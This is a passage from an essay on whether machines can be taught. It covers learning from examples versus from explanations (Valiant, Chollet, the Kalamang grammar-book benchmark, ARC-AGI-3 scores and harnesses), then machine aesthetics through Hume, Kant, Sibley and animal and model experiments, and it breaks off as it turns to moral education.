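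Engineers can give identical copies of a model different lessons and compare the results. Schoolteachers can't do this, because no child can be taught twice from the same starting point. One copy can get the examples alone, another the examples with an explanation, and a third the examples with a false explanation. Over enough runs, any difference in the results must come from the lesson.

### Learning from examples and from instructions

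Leslie Valiant has given the most exact definition of something like teachability. Valiant (2024), in *The Parameters of Educability*, defines educability as a capability for acquiring and applying knowledge, and builds it from three parts:

- (A) learning from experience, by generalising from examples
- (B) learning from instruction, by taking in an explicit rule, recipe or program and then applying it to particular situations
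- (C) chaining together things learned in either way, possibly at very different times, and applying the combination.

The system also needs a "Mind's Eye", a kind of working memory that represents several objects and the relations between them, and the ability to use arbitrary names for new concepts. Valiant gives the rule that something is an elephant if one of its parts is a tusk. A pupil might learn from pictures what tusks look like (A), hear the rule from a teacher a year later (B), and combine the two when seeing an animal in a zoo (C).

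Part A has a mathematical definition, which Valiant published in 1984. Roughly, a system can learn a class of rules if, after a manageable number of examples and a manageable amount of computing, it will probably have found a rule that is approximately right. "Probably" means with a probability of at least 1 − δ, and "approximately right" means wrong about at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same source. If the correct rule is one of N possible rules, a standard result says that

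m = (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough for any learner that finds a rule fitting all of them. Suppose we describe animals by 20 yes-or-no features, and a rule can require, forbid or ignore each one. Then N is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. To be 95% sure of a rule that is wrong at most 10% of the time, 250 examples are enough. A teacher could state the correct rule in a sentence. This is why a test with few lessons has to include explanations, and why Turing wanted more than rewards and punishments for his child machine.

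Part B is easy to satisfy on its own. Valiant defines it in terms of Turing's universal machine, a computer that can run any program, so any laptop already has something like it. He claims that only the three parts together describe what is distinctive about human cognition, and that present AI systems essentially have only part A. That describes their training well, but it seems to understate what they can do once trained, since the models in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments drew conclusions from facts stated in the prompt.

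The elephant rule would also classify a walrus as an elephant, and nothing in the definition stops a pupil from believing it. Valiant calls this a fundamental vulnerability of any educable system, which needs a further policy for deciding what to believe. The system might judge the source. Up to the age of three, children tend to believe a familiar person over a stranger even if the familiar person has misnamed things before, but by five they prefer the stranger with the better record. Or the system might check the new rule against examples it remembers, combine it with other beliefs to look for a contradiction, or run an experiment. Without such a policy, a machine could be educable in Valiant's sense and still believe everything it was told. Correcting it by argument, with some bad arguments included, would test whether it can decide what to believe.

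Valiant also argues that no single score could rank educated systems, because different teaching materials will produce systems that can't be compared on one measure, even if everything else is the same. So a tester comparing two machines should at least give them the same lessons.

### What to ask after the lesson

The tester still has to decide what the machine should be able to do once it has had the lesson. In 2017 Kristinn Thórisson's group in Reykjavik proposed testing understanding by the purposes it serves. According to Bieger and Thórisson, in *Evaluating Understanding*, a system understands a phenomenon to the extent that its internal model captures the relations among the phenomenon's parts and between the phenomenon and other things. This is a model-based account, but their evidence for a good model is the ability to do four things with it. Their example is a circuit that adds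 three binary digits:

- Prediction, which can run backwards as well as forwards. If an AND gate's output is 1, both of its inputs must have been 1. If its output is 0, there are three possibilities, and the system should know that.
- Achieving goals. The system might have to produce a certain output before a deadline while keeping another point in the circuit at 0, although it controls only two of the three inputs.
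- Explanation. If an AND gate has just switched on, and one input was on all along while the other has only just come on, a good explanation picks out the second input.
- Creation or re-creation. Given one AND gate and three NOT gates, the system should be able to build an OR gate, since "A or B" is the same as "not (not A and not B)".

Thórisson and Kremelberg explain in *Do Machines Understand?* that one task isn't enough to test understanding, because someone can complete a task by following a list of instructions without understanding it. Someone can also fail a task for reasons unrelated to understanding. Bieger and Thórisson concede that a system without understanding might pass some of the four tests, but think it unlikely to pass them all. They offer no experiment to support this. They also wrote that virtually no AI system could explain anything, but language models now explain fluently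 and sometimes can't apply what they have explained, so explanation may now be the easiest of the four tests to pass without understanding.

The tester can turn these into tests of teachability by giving them before and after a lesson, as Bieger and Thórisson suggest. They would also record how much the system needed to know beforehand, whether it needed a tutor, and whether understanding one thing helped it learn a related one. To find the limits of a system's knowledge, they recommend questions such as how one would play tennis in microgravity. A sensible answer requires some grasp of both tennis and microgravity.

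Thórisson and Kremelberg go further and treat the ability to acquire new understanding on one's own as central to understanding in general. They would say that if two systems differ only in this ability, only the one that has it understands. That seems too strong, because it would deny understanding to the physicist who can't form new memories. This ability also differs from teachability, since a system might discover a great deal alone and still be unable to follow an explanation.

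### How much the skill cost

The requirements that the subject be absent from the machine's training and that the lessons be few draw partly on the work of François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill by building knowledge of the task into the system or by supplying unlimited training data. Even a table that answers each new case by finding the most similar old one could master any video game if it had enough recorded play. His main example was OpenAI Five, which learned the game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

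Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills. Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to the system's intelligence, and the total is an average over a stated range of tasks, weighted by how much we value each. Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is the relevant information it got while learning. Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how far the test cases go beyond what the simplest rule fitting the lessons would handle. Suppose two systems reach full skill (1) on a task of difficulty 0.8, and both start with priors of 0.2. If the first needs experience of 0.2 and the second 0.8, they score 2 and 0.8. (These numbers are invented.)

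Nobody can calculate the score exactly for a real model, because the definitions use the length of the shortest possible program for a job, and no general method can find that length. Chollet's practical answer was to design tests that keep the denominator roughly constant. The tasks should be new to the system and its developers, nobody should be able to generate endless practice material for them, and they should assume only what people know almost from birth, such as that objects persist and can be counted.

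*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that our broad idea of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is one sign of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet's formula would count an explanation as experience, so a system that learned more from one sentence than others learn from a hundred examples would score well. But his tests avoid language, so they can't show whether a system can be taught this way.

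A more familiar proposal, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, does badly by these standards. He suggested that a robot should enrol at a university, take the same classes as the human students and earn a degree. The robot would get explanations, and good exams would require some transfer. But language models have already been trained on text about nearly every subject that universities teach, so the subject wouldn't be new and the lectures wouldn't be the robot's only source. A degree also relies on exams made for people, and it doesn't require students to respond to objections, except perhaps in a seminar, or to remember much after the last exam.

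### A language from one book

Kalamang meets the first two requirements better than any university subject does. Fewer than 200 people speak it, in eastern Indonesia, and it has almost no presence online. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, gave language models material from a linguist's grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and asked them to translate new ones. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters it shared with a correct one:

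| Direction | Best model in 2023 | A person who studied the same material |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

The following year, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person had. This looks like an excellent example of a machine being taught, because a grammar book is mostly explanations.

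The grammar book also contains many example sentences with translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of the examples and the grammatical explanations separately. They found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples and hardly any from the explanations. An ordinary translation model fine-tuned on the example sentences also performed comparably to a language model given the book. In this experiment, then, the success that seemed to show that the models could be taught mostly showed that they could learn from examples.

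The models may still have been able to use explanations. Aycock and colleagues found that a summary of the language's grammatical features helped with tasks more directly about grammar, such as judging whether a sentence was well formed. Translation scores may be a poor way to detect grammatical knowledge, because a translation with the right words in the wrong order still shares most of its short runs of letters with the correct one. Nobody appears to have given a person only the example sentences, so we don't know how much the explanations contributed to the human scores either.

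The contents of "the book" also vary. *Cartridges* (2025), a later project that used the benchmark, lists several versions. The medium one, of about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), consists of an overview chapter, a table of word parts and the complete bilingual word list. This version is closer to a dictionary than to a course of explanations. A longer version, of about 100,000 tokens, has the chapters that seemed most important for translation.

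*SIEVE* (2026), which is about getting what a text teaches into a model's weights, breaks the medium version and 375 sentence pairs into groups of word translations, single grammar rules and example sentences. A tester could withhold one of these rules and check whether the model gets the sentences that depend on it wrong. The paper prints no sample questions from the benchmark, to prevent leaks. Kalamang is a good test only while it stays out of the training data, and each publication that quotes the material makes that less likely.

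### Games without instructions

Chollet's own tests have the same problem. His first set, ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from about three examples. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving puzzles from the second set, used their number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) in its reasoning without having been told the code. The Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, concluded that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. It is also uncertain how far solvers can use a rule they have found, and *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether they can apply rules inferred from the older puzzles to closely related cases.

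ARC-AGI-3, the third set, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to find a way through a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy enough for the player to learn how the game works, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The Foundation keeps most of the games private, and made these harder than the public ones and different in kind.

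The score depends on how many actions the machine needs compared with a person. If a fairly typical person finishes a level in h actions and the machine takes a actions, the machine gets (h/a)² for that level, with a cap on how much it can gain by beating the person. A machine that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Counting actions comes close to Chollet's idea of counting experience, although it leaves out whatever the developers did beforehand.

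The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Even so, the best frontier model at the release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the revised scale. (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best score as 0.37%, on the original scale, which compared machines with the second-best of ten people.) By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. Then in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported these scores for a new OpenAI model, at different settings for how much it should reason:

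| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. The two harnesses here differ in what the model keeps between moves. In the standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. Since the model scores 96.7% there even with its reasoning effort set to none, most of the difference seems to come from what it retains rather than how long it reasons. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in an older model. With these features, that model solved all six levels of one game,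 when no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models' standard scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, wrongly set the 99.9% beside an older model's 7.8% from the standard harness. But the higher figure isn't cheating. Human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. As The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports, Chollet accepts general features that are open to all of a company's customers, and rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. That distinction matters, because one specially built harness had raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. (In the Foundation's competition, where programs get one graphics processor, nine hours and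 no internet, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53, which is not comparable with any of these.)

With the second harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which designed the test and had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra also kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand of its own. On a model-based account, these notes would count in its favour, since they look more like EQUATION than LOOK-UP.

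Some of the skill may still have come from practice on similar games. OpenAI released the model after the format of the games was public, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of this practice either model had. The evidence on Opus 5 is mixed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, which suggests that it had met something similar before. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor.

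### Adding a teacher

Even if none of a 99.9% score is due to practice on similar games, it shows only that a machine can learn from experience, the first of Valiant's three parts. No teacher explains anything in these games, and the only correction is that a move fails. A machine could do very well at them and still learn nothing from an explanation, just as some gifted self-taught people learn little in a classroom.

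Testers could add a teacher and change little else. Suppose one copy of a model needs 60 actions to finish a level on its own. A second copy, which has watched someone finish a similar level, needs 55. A third gets a one-sentence explanation, that guards can't see a player who is carrying a block, and needs 30. The example would then save 5 actions and the explanation 30, whereas in the Kalamang experiments the same comparison favored the examples. A fourth copy could get a false explanation. If it is fully teachable, it will drop the rule after losing a few actions and seeing that the guards do react, while a merely obedient copy will keep walking into them.

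The games would have to be harder than the present ones, because GPT-6 Astra needs so few actions in those that an explanation could hardly save it any. The rule being explained should be one that players rarely discover on their own, for instance because it has no effect until the hundredth move.

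## Can a machine be taught aesthetics?

In a game, a pupil who believes a false explanation soon finds out, because the guards react. Someone who wrongly believes that a clumsy vase is delicate gets no such feedback. In aesthetics, the judging of beauty and art, the main sign of a mistake is that other people disagree, and they may be the ones who are wrong. So it is less clear than in physics what a pupil has to learn, or how a teacher can help.

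### Learning taste

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that people learn taste mainly through practice and comparison. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) he retold a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who tasted a wine. Both called it good, but one noticed a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughed at them until the barrel was empty and an old key on a leather strap turned up at the bottom.

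Hume thought a judge of art needs the same delicacy. A beginner can say only whether he likes a painting as a whole, while a practised judge notices its particular merits and faults. A judge must also compare works, because someone who has seen only crude ones will admire them. Hume required good sense and freedom from prejudice as well, and took the joint verdict of such judges as the standard of taste.

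A machine should do well on practice and comparison, two of Hume's requirements for an ideal judge, since it can train on more paintings than anyone could look at in a lifetime. But when critics disagree about a poem, no independent check shows who is right. Developers have to train on people's verdicts, and those usually come from whoever was available rather than from ideal judges.

Immanuel Kant set a harder standard in 1790. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment*, he held that a judgement of taste must rest on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure and must claim to hold for everyone. He concluded that nobody can prove such a judgement from rules or adopt it from someone else. If a dish tastes bad to him, a list of its excellent ingredients won't change his mind, and a critic's rules won't make him like a poem he doesn't enjoy. Kant did think taste could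 improve. His example is a young poet who believes in his poem despite the opinion of the public and his friends, then changes his mind years later, when practice has sharpened his own judgement. By this standard, a pupil who gives up a verdict only because the teacher disagrees has not learned taste.

The British philosopher Richard Wollheim stated a related principle in 1980, that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the object and that people can pass them on to one another only within narrow limits. The principle explains why it is odd to call a film beautiful after only hearing about it. But we have good reason to believe that the statue of Athena in the Parthenon was magnificent, although nobody has seen it for over a thousand years. Malcolm Budd replied to Wollheim that we can learn from others that a work is beautiful, but we can't appreciate its beauty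 that way. Robert Hopkins suggested that others can give us this knowledge, but that relying on it breaks a rule of aesthetic practice.

A model that has only read about paintings is like someone who has only heard about a film. A model that takes in images has more than secondhand descriptions, but whether it is acquainted with a painting in Wollheim's sense depends on whether acquaintance requires experiencing the painting or only having access to it.

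### Sibley's man without taste

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the philosopher Frank Sibley described someone very much like these models. He separated two kinds of remark about art. Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can see that a painting uses pale blues and has kneeling figures in the foreground, but it takes taste to see that it is serene or lacks balance. By "taste" Sibley meant an ability to notice things, not a set of likes and dislikes.

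Aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features. A vase is delicate because of its pale colour and its curve. But Sibley argued that no list of ordinary features is ever enough to guarantee that an aesthetic term applies. He compared three sorts of concept:

- "Square" has strict conditions, four equal sides and four right angles.
- "Intelligent" has looser ones. Being good at chess, following complicated instructions and marshalling evidence all count towards intelligence and never against it, and with enough such features nobody can deny that a person is intelligent.
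- "Delicate" has no such conditions. Paleness, slimness and gentle curves are typical of delicate things, but they are just as typical of insipid and anaemic ones. The very colour that makes one picture delicate may spoil another.

However, features can rule out a term. A painting that consists only of a few bars of very pale blue and grey on pale fawn can't be garish.

Sibley imagined a man who has no taste and wants to hide it. By observing what people call delicate, the man works out some generalisations that often let him use the word correctly. Sibley thought the man was "not even beginning to show an awareness of what delicacy is". When he calls a vase delicate, he is guessing that it is delicate rather than seeing that it is. Sibley thought that someone who could often use "intelligent" correctly by following rules, however, would have begun to grasp that concept. If Sibley is right,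 success on new cases is some evidence of understanding in most subjects but may be none in aesthetics.

A program trained to predict which vases people call delicate resembles this man in some respects. His generalisations are about kinds of feature, so a slight change in an object can make them wrong without warning, but a network doesn't have to work with a short list of features. If delicacy depends on a picture's exact colours and shapes, then two identical pictures can't differ in delicacy, so there must be some function, however complicated, from pixels to the right answer. Sibley showed that nobody could state this function as a set of conditions, but that doesn't stop a network from learning to approximate it. As he pointed out, people also learn these words from examples, not rules.

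Even with a better score, the man wouldn't realize we were deceiving him if we called a clumsy vase delicate and made up an explanation. He would also still have no more reason to choose beautiful objects for himself than a deaf man has to avoid noisy places.

A tester can check whether a machine understands aesthetic explanations as in any other subject, by mixing bad explanations with good ones. For example, the tester might tell it that a heavy, awkward vase is delicate because of its thick rim. It is harder to test whether the machine has any use for beautiful objects, because a developer can easily train it to select the objects people find beautiful without giving it any use for them.

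So taste combines several achievements. Sibley's man could sort works by style and predict what people will like. He would have trouble giving reasons that help others see something in a work, and no work ever moves him.

### Sorting by style

Pigeons can sort paintings by style. In *Pigeons' discrimination of paintings by Monet and Picasso*, Watanabe, Sakamoto and Wakita (1995) rewarded pigeons for responding to paintings by one artist and not the other. According to Vokey and Tangen's *Learning an Artist's Style*, each pigeon saw ten paintings by each artist and took between 6 and 22 rounds of training to direct 90% of its responses to the right artist's paintings twice in a row.

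Watanabe and colleagues then checked whether the pigeons were relying on Monet's palette or Picasso's sharp edges. The pigeons could still tell the paintings apart when the colour was removed or the pictures were blurred, so they weren't relying on either. They also responded correctly to new paintings by both artists, and tended to treat Cézanne like Monet and Braque like Picasso. Gizmodo reports that they failed with upside-down Monets but not with upside-down Picassos, perhaps because a Monet shows recognisable objects that have a right way up.

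This is a held-out test with some transfer, and the pigeons passed it. But few people would say that a pigeon understands cubism, and Vokey and Tangen showed that a simple program can get the same results. They cut random squares out of the same paintings and turned each into a list of 30,000 numbers for its colours. They then found the patterns of light and colour that best accounted for the differences among the squares, and measured how much of each pattern a square contained. The program classified each square by a weighted sum of these amounts. With about eight patterns, it did nearly as well as it ever did. It also worked when the squares were blurred or had no colour, and it grouped Braque with Picasso and Cézanne with Monet. This shows that a method this simple is enough for the task, but not that pigeons use it.

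*Honeybees can discriminate between Monet and Picasso paintings* (2013) extends the result to insects. *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques* points out that a learner can use a crude cue to sort only two categories, so its experiment had monkeys sort small fragments of paintings into four categories at once. The monkeys performed much as people did. Animals and very simple programs can therefore be trained to sort paintings by style, and that ability is weak evidence of anything more.

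### Predicting what people will like

Research on machine taste has mainly aimed to predict how people will rate images. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) mentions NIMA, a network that predicts how a group of people will score a photograph. Google researchers published it in 2017 and trained it on about 250,000 pictures from an online photography contest, each with around 200 scores between 1 and 10. On new photographs, its ranking correlated with people's ranking at about 0.6, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Q-Align, a 2023 system built on a language model that takes images, reached about 0.8.

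These programs are good at what Sibley's man does. They predict the average score from people who disagree, so a perfect predictor would not share any one person's taste. It would also share any prejudices the crowd had, whereas Hume wanted judges without prejudice. Its verdicts would change whenever developers retrained it on a different crowd's scores, so they are all borrowed in Kant's sense.

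Training can also make a machine produce what people like, and the best evidence is about prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. The writers got 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same material in a prompt.

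The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had a model describe what happens in each, and trained GPT-4o to turn the description back into the author's words. They excluded the passages the writers had to imitate from the training data.

The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. (No writer judged their own work.) They chose the machine's passage this often:

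| Question | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the author's style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Better written, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned models | 74% | 80% |
| Better written, fine-tuned models | 58% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mostly report odds ratios, which sound more dramatic than percentages. The percentages for the prompted models are conversions of these ratios. For fine-tuned style, the experts chose the machine at odds of about 2.9 to 1. The reported odds ratio is 8.16 because it divides the odds of choosing the machine by the odds of choosing the human, which squares the ordinary odds. It doesn't mean that the experts chose the machine eight times as often.

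The prompted models received a written explanation of the style and examples of it, so that part of the experiment is close to a test of teachability. By the experts' judgement, people made much better use of the same material. Fine-tuning reversed the result, though it supplied only more of the author's prose to reproduce and no explanation of the style. It also seems to have removed faults in the models' writing. Software for detecting machine writing flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and clichés accounted for part of the experts' dislike of the flagged passages.

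The experiment has limits. The models date from 2024. Nobody had to decide what the passage should be about, which is a large part of writing. The human competitors were imitating someone else's voice, and a 450-word passage can't show whether a style would hold up over a novel. A fine-tuned model that writes a good sentence may still be unable to pick the better of two sentences.

It is also unclear whose preferences should count. Agreement among readers is often measured by kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa for the quality of the prompted passages was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the general readers. The general readers preferred the machine's writing overall, but they hardly agreed about which passages were better.

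*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) apparently describes the same writing experiment, with 131 general readers, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it adds the reasons readers gave for their preferences. General readers mostly wrote that a passage flowed well or was easier to follow. Experts wrote about the narrator's voice, a character's inner life, and what an image or sentence structure did for the passage as a whole. The researchers then interviewed 21 of the writers and told them they had preferred a machine's passages. Many lost confidence in their own judgement, and some decided that the value of writing lay in the process and intention behind it rather than its quality.

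Kant would probably have told these writers to keep their verdicts, since the words on the page hadn't changed. But people also think less of a painting when they learn it is a forgery, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a mistake. The writers had a reason to reconsider if a work's origin is part of what we judge. Otherwise, the reluctance to praise the machine's prose is the kind of prejudice Hume wanted judges to lose.

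### Giving reasons that help others to see

A critic can't prove that a painting is graceful, but Sibley thought that a critic can bring people to see that it is. The critic succeeds when the other person sees it. Sibley listed the usual methods. A critic can point out an ordinary feature, such as the tiny figure of Icarus in Bruegel's painting, name the quality, or connect the two. The critic can also use metaphors, or ask how flat the picture would be if a certain yellow were lighter and further to the right. Repeating the point in different words can help, and sometimes a sweep of the arm helps more than talking.

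People teach children aesthetic words this way too, and Sibley thought it works only because children already respond in suitable ways. A child skips or claps to music before anyone calls it jolly, and "without this natural tendency our training would get nowhere". If so, a machine without such responses could not be taught aesthetics, however well it did in training. But Sibley was describing how people learn, and he gave no argument that this is the only way to learn the words.

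Language models can produce criticism. Ghiasvand and colleagues collected 1,227 photographs that people had posted on a Reddit forum to ask for advice, each with three critiques from other members, and had nine models write critiques too. On a rough measure of shared topics, every model's critiques were closer to the human ones (0.59 to 0.65) than the human ones were to one another (0.51). But the scores hardly changed when the researchers gave the models only the photograph's title and the poster's message. Much of the similarity therefore came from the message and from a general style of talking about photographs, which a model can use without seeing the photograph.

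Two people and four models compared pairs of critiques, and both groups rated them close to "mostly different" in substance. The human critics wrote 54 words on average and picked out a few points. The models wrote two or three times as much and covered nearly everything, although the instructions allowed as few as 50 words. Smaller models treated likely flaws as deliberate choices, as one would expect of Sibley's man if he had learned that photographers like praise. The largest models named the defect and answered the question. All four model judges preferred the largest models' critiques to the human ones, but their preferences are hard to trust because, on identical pairs, they chose the smaller models' critiques anywhere from 9% to 81% of the time.

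*Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 294 works from six traditions. It distinguished five levels of criticism: visual description, technique, symbolism, historical context and the tradition's philosophy of art. The models did well at description and worse at interpretation. For Shen Zhou's Ming-dynasty painting of a farewell, one model offered generic praise, while an expert identified particular brush techniques and the conventions of such scenes. Critiques of Western works also scored higher than critiques of works from the other traditions.

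These scores are least reliable for interpretation. Claude Opus 4.5, itself one of the 15 models tested, assigned them by comparing each critique with an expert's. When pairs of human experts rated critiques independently, their agreement on breadth and overall quality was 0.54 on a kappa-like scale, but only 0.35 on depth, accuracy and fit with the tradition.

The models' weakness in interpretation is not a sign that they lack experiences, because people learn from books what the convention for a farewell scene is or what a plum blossom stands for. A model that missed these things could presumably learn them the same way. It is more doubtful whether it could learn to show someone the sadness in the picture.

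Neither study measured the effect on the reader. A more direct test would follow Sibley's idea that a good critic makes people see. One group would look at a painting with no commentary, a second would read a human critic's commentary on it, and a third would read a model's. Everyone would then see the original beside a copy with a change to the colour or position that the critics said held the picture together, and say which is better and why. If the model's readers do as well as the human critic's and better than those who read nothing, its reasons have helped them to see. Some readers should also get commentary that a model wrote without seeing the picture, since any praise may make people look longer.

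A model can give a helpful reason for an aesthetic judgment even if that reason played no part in reaching it. *Special and General Computational Aesthetics* (2026) cautions that researchers would need to check separately whether a model's stated reasons reflect how it reached its evaluation. People, too, often can't say why they like something and then accept whatever explanation a good critic offers. Sibley allowed for this when he said that a critic often puts his finger on something that strikes us as right. We can therefore still use a model's reasons when looking at a painting, even if this doubt makes them less reliable evidence of how the model works.

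### Metaphor and nonsense

In *A new Turing test*, the literary scholar Irving Massey (2021) claims that machines fail at an earlier point, because a computer can't tell a metaphor from nonsense. He had loved a short poem by the eighteenth-century librettist Metastasio, in which the speaker promises to go on adoring her beloved even when she herself is cold ashes in an urn. A colleague told him that it was conventional verse, mass-produced for the opera. Massey was hurt, but he taught himself to switch between his own reading and his colleague's, in which the lines were dead words. He then learned to do the same with ordinary metaphors such as "having a green thumb".

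The evidence counts against this as a claim about what machines can do. In 2023 Nicholas Ichien and colleagues gave GPT-4 metaphors from Serbian poetry, newly translated into English so that they were unlikely to be in its training data. Judges who didn't know a machine was involved rated its interpretations above those of college students. Massey himself concedes that a computer trained on millions of metaphors would probably learn to identify them.

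A fluent model may interpret metaphors well and still fail to tell them from nonsense, because it may find a meaning in anything. A fair test would mix poets' phrases with random ones of the same form, and count how often the model finds a deep meaning in the random ones. People would have to take the test too, because they readily find meanings where nobody put any. A human reader could take Massey's own hard case, Robert Hass's phrase "ransacked moonlight", as either a meaningful metaphor or nonsense.

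Massey falls back on the claim that a computer could not choose to stop seeing a metaphor as a metaphor. A language model can take "green thumb" literally and describe a person with a lime-coloured thumb, but it does this on request. Massey admits that engineers could train a machine to make the switch unpredictably, as a person might, but says that its behaviour would then prove nothing. This leaves him without a test, since he would reject any result a machine could produce. He cares about how it feels to see a metaphor as a metaphor and how it feels to stop.

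### Being moved

Being moved by a work depends, by definition, on having experiences, but the other three achievements may not. Some people with normal hearing get no pleasure from music, a condition psychologists call musical anhedonia, yet they can still recognise whether a piece is sad or cheerful. So a person can hear the sadness in a song without enjoying it or being moved by it, although these people do enjoy other things and may have learned the relevant words from those experiences. They could have taste in music on Sibley's account, but they could not make a judgement of taste about it on Kant's, because they lack the pleasure that such a judgement must be based on.

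Training can produce a preference that has nothing to do with a work's merits. Watanabe (2013), in *Preference for and Discrimination of Paintings by Mice*, found that most mice showed no preference between Renoir and Picasso, or between Kandinsky and Mondrian. But after he gave mice morphine while they looked at one painter's works, they preferred those works and new ones by the same painter. The mice presumably felt something, but they liked the morphine rather than the paintings. A model that developers reward for favouring certain pictures acquires its preference in much the same way, and it is uncertain whether the model feels anything.

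A teacher often hopes that a pupil will eventually be moved, and has some evidence of this if the pupil goes back to the Schubert setting of Metastasio's lines when there is no exam to pass. A language model will readily write that the song is heartbreaking, but it has trained on so much writing by people who were moved by songs that it would very likely write this whether or not it felt anything.

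## Can a machine be taught ethics?

A pupil may learn what people call wrong, understand why it is wrong, or act accordingly, and may do any one of these without the others. Someone can explain why stealing is wrong and still steal, while a well-drilled child may never steal and yet be unable to say what is wrong with it. Such gaps matter more in ethics than in music, because a listener who calls a song heartbreaking without ever being moved by it does no harm.

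### Habits and reasons

Aristotle thought that moral education has to start with conduct. According to the *Nicomachean Ethics*, people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn to build by building. A child brought up this way learns "the that" (that certain acts are fine and others shameful) and comes to enjoy the fine ones. Only then can she profit from lectures on "the because" (why they are fine or shameful). A just act doesn't prove that she is just, as a correct sentence written by luck or from dictation doesn't prove that the writer knows grammar. To be just, she must know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a settled character.

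Training a model on people's approval looks a little like habituation, but it requires no enjoyment, and it is hard to say what would count as a model choosing something for its own sake. A settled character is easier to test for, because a tester can change circumstances that shouldn't matter and see whether the model's conduct changes.

John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that nobody could write ethics down as a set of rules. "Return what you have borrowed" sounds right, but in an example of Plato's it seems wrong when the lender has gone mad and wants his weapon back. We can add an exception for madness, but McDowell thought that however subtle the code, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike us as wrong. He compared a kind person's knowledge to perception, and drew on Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following to argue that even continuing a series by adding 2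 doesn't rest on the sort of code we expect.

This is a serious objection to programming ethics by hand, but a weaker one to training, since a network can learn from cases what nobody can put into rules, as it can learn to apply Sibley's "delicate". Testing the network is still hard. If no set of rules gives the right answers, somebody has to judge the network's answers, and the test can be no better than that person's judgement.

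Alison Hills, in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), describes what it takes to understand why an act is wrong, and her account is easier to turn into a test. Suppose it is wrong to read your flatmate's diary because she hasn't agreed to it. On Hills's account, if you understand this you can:

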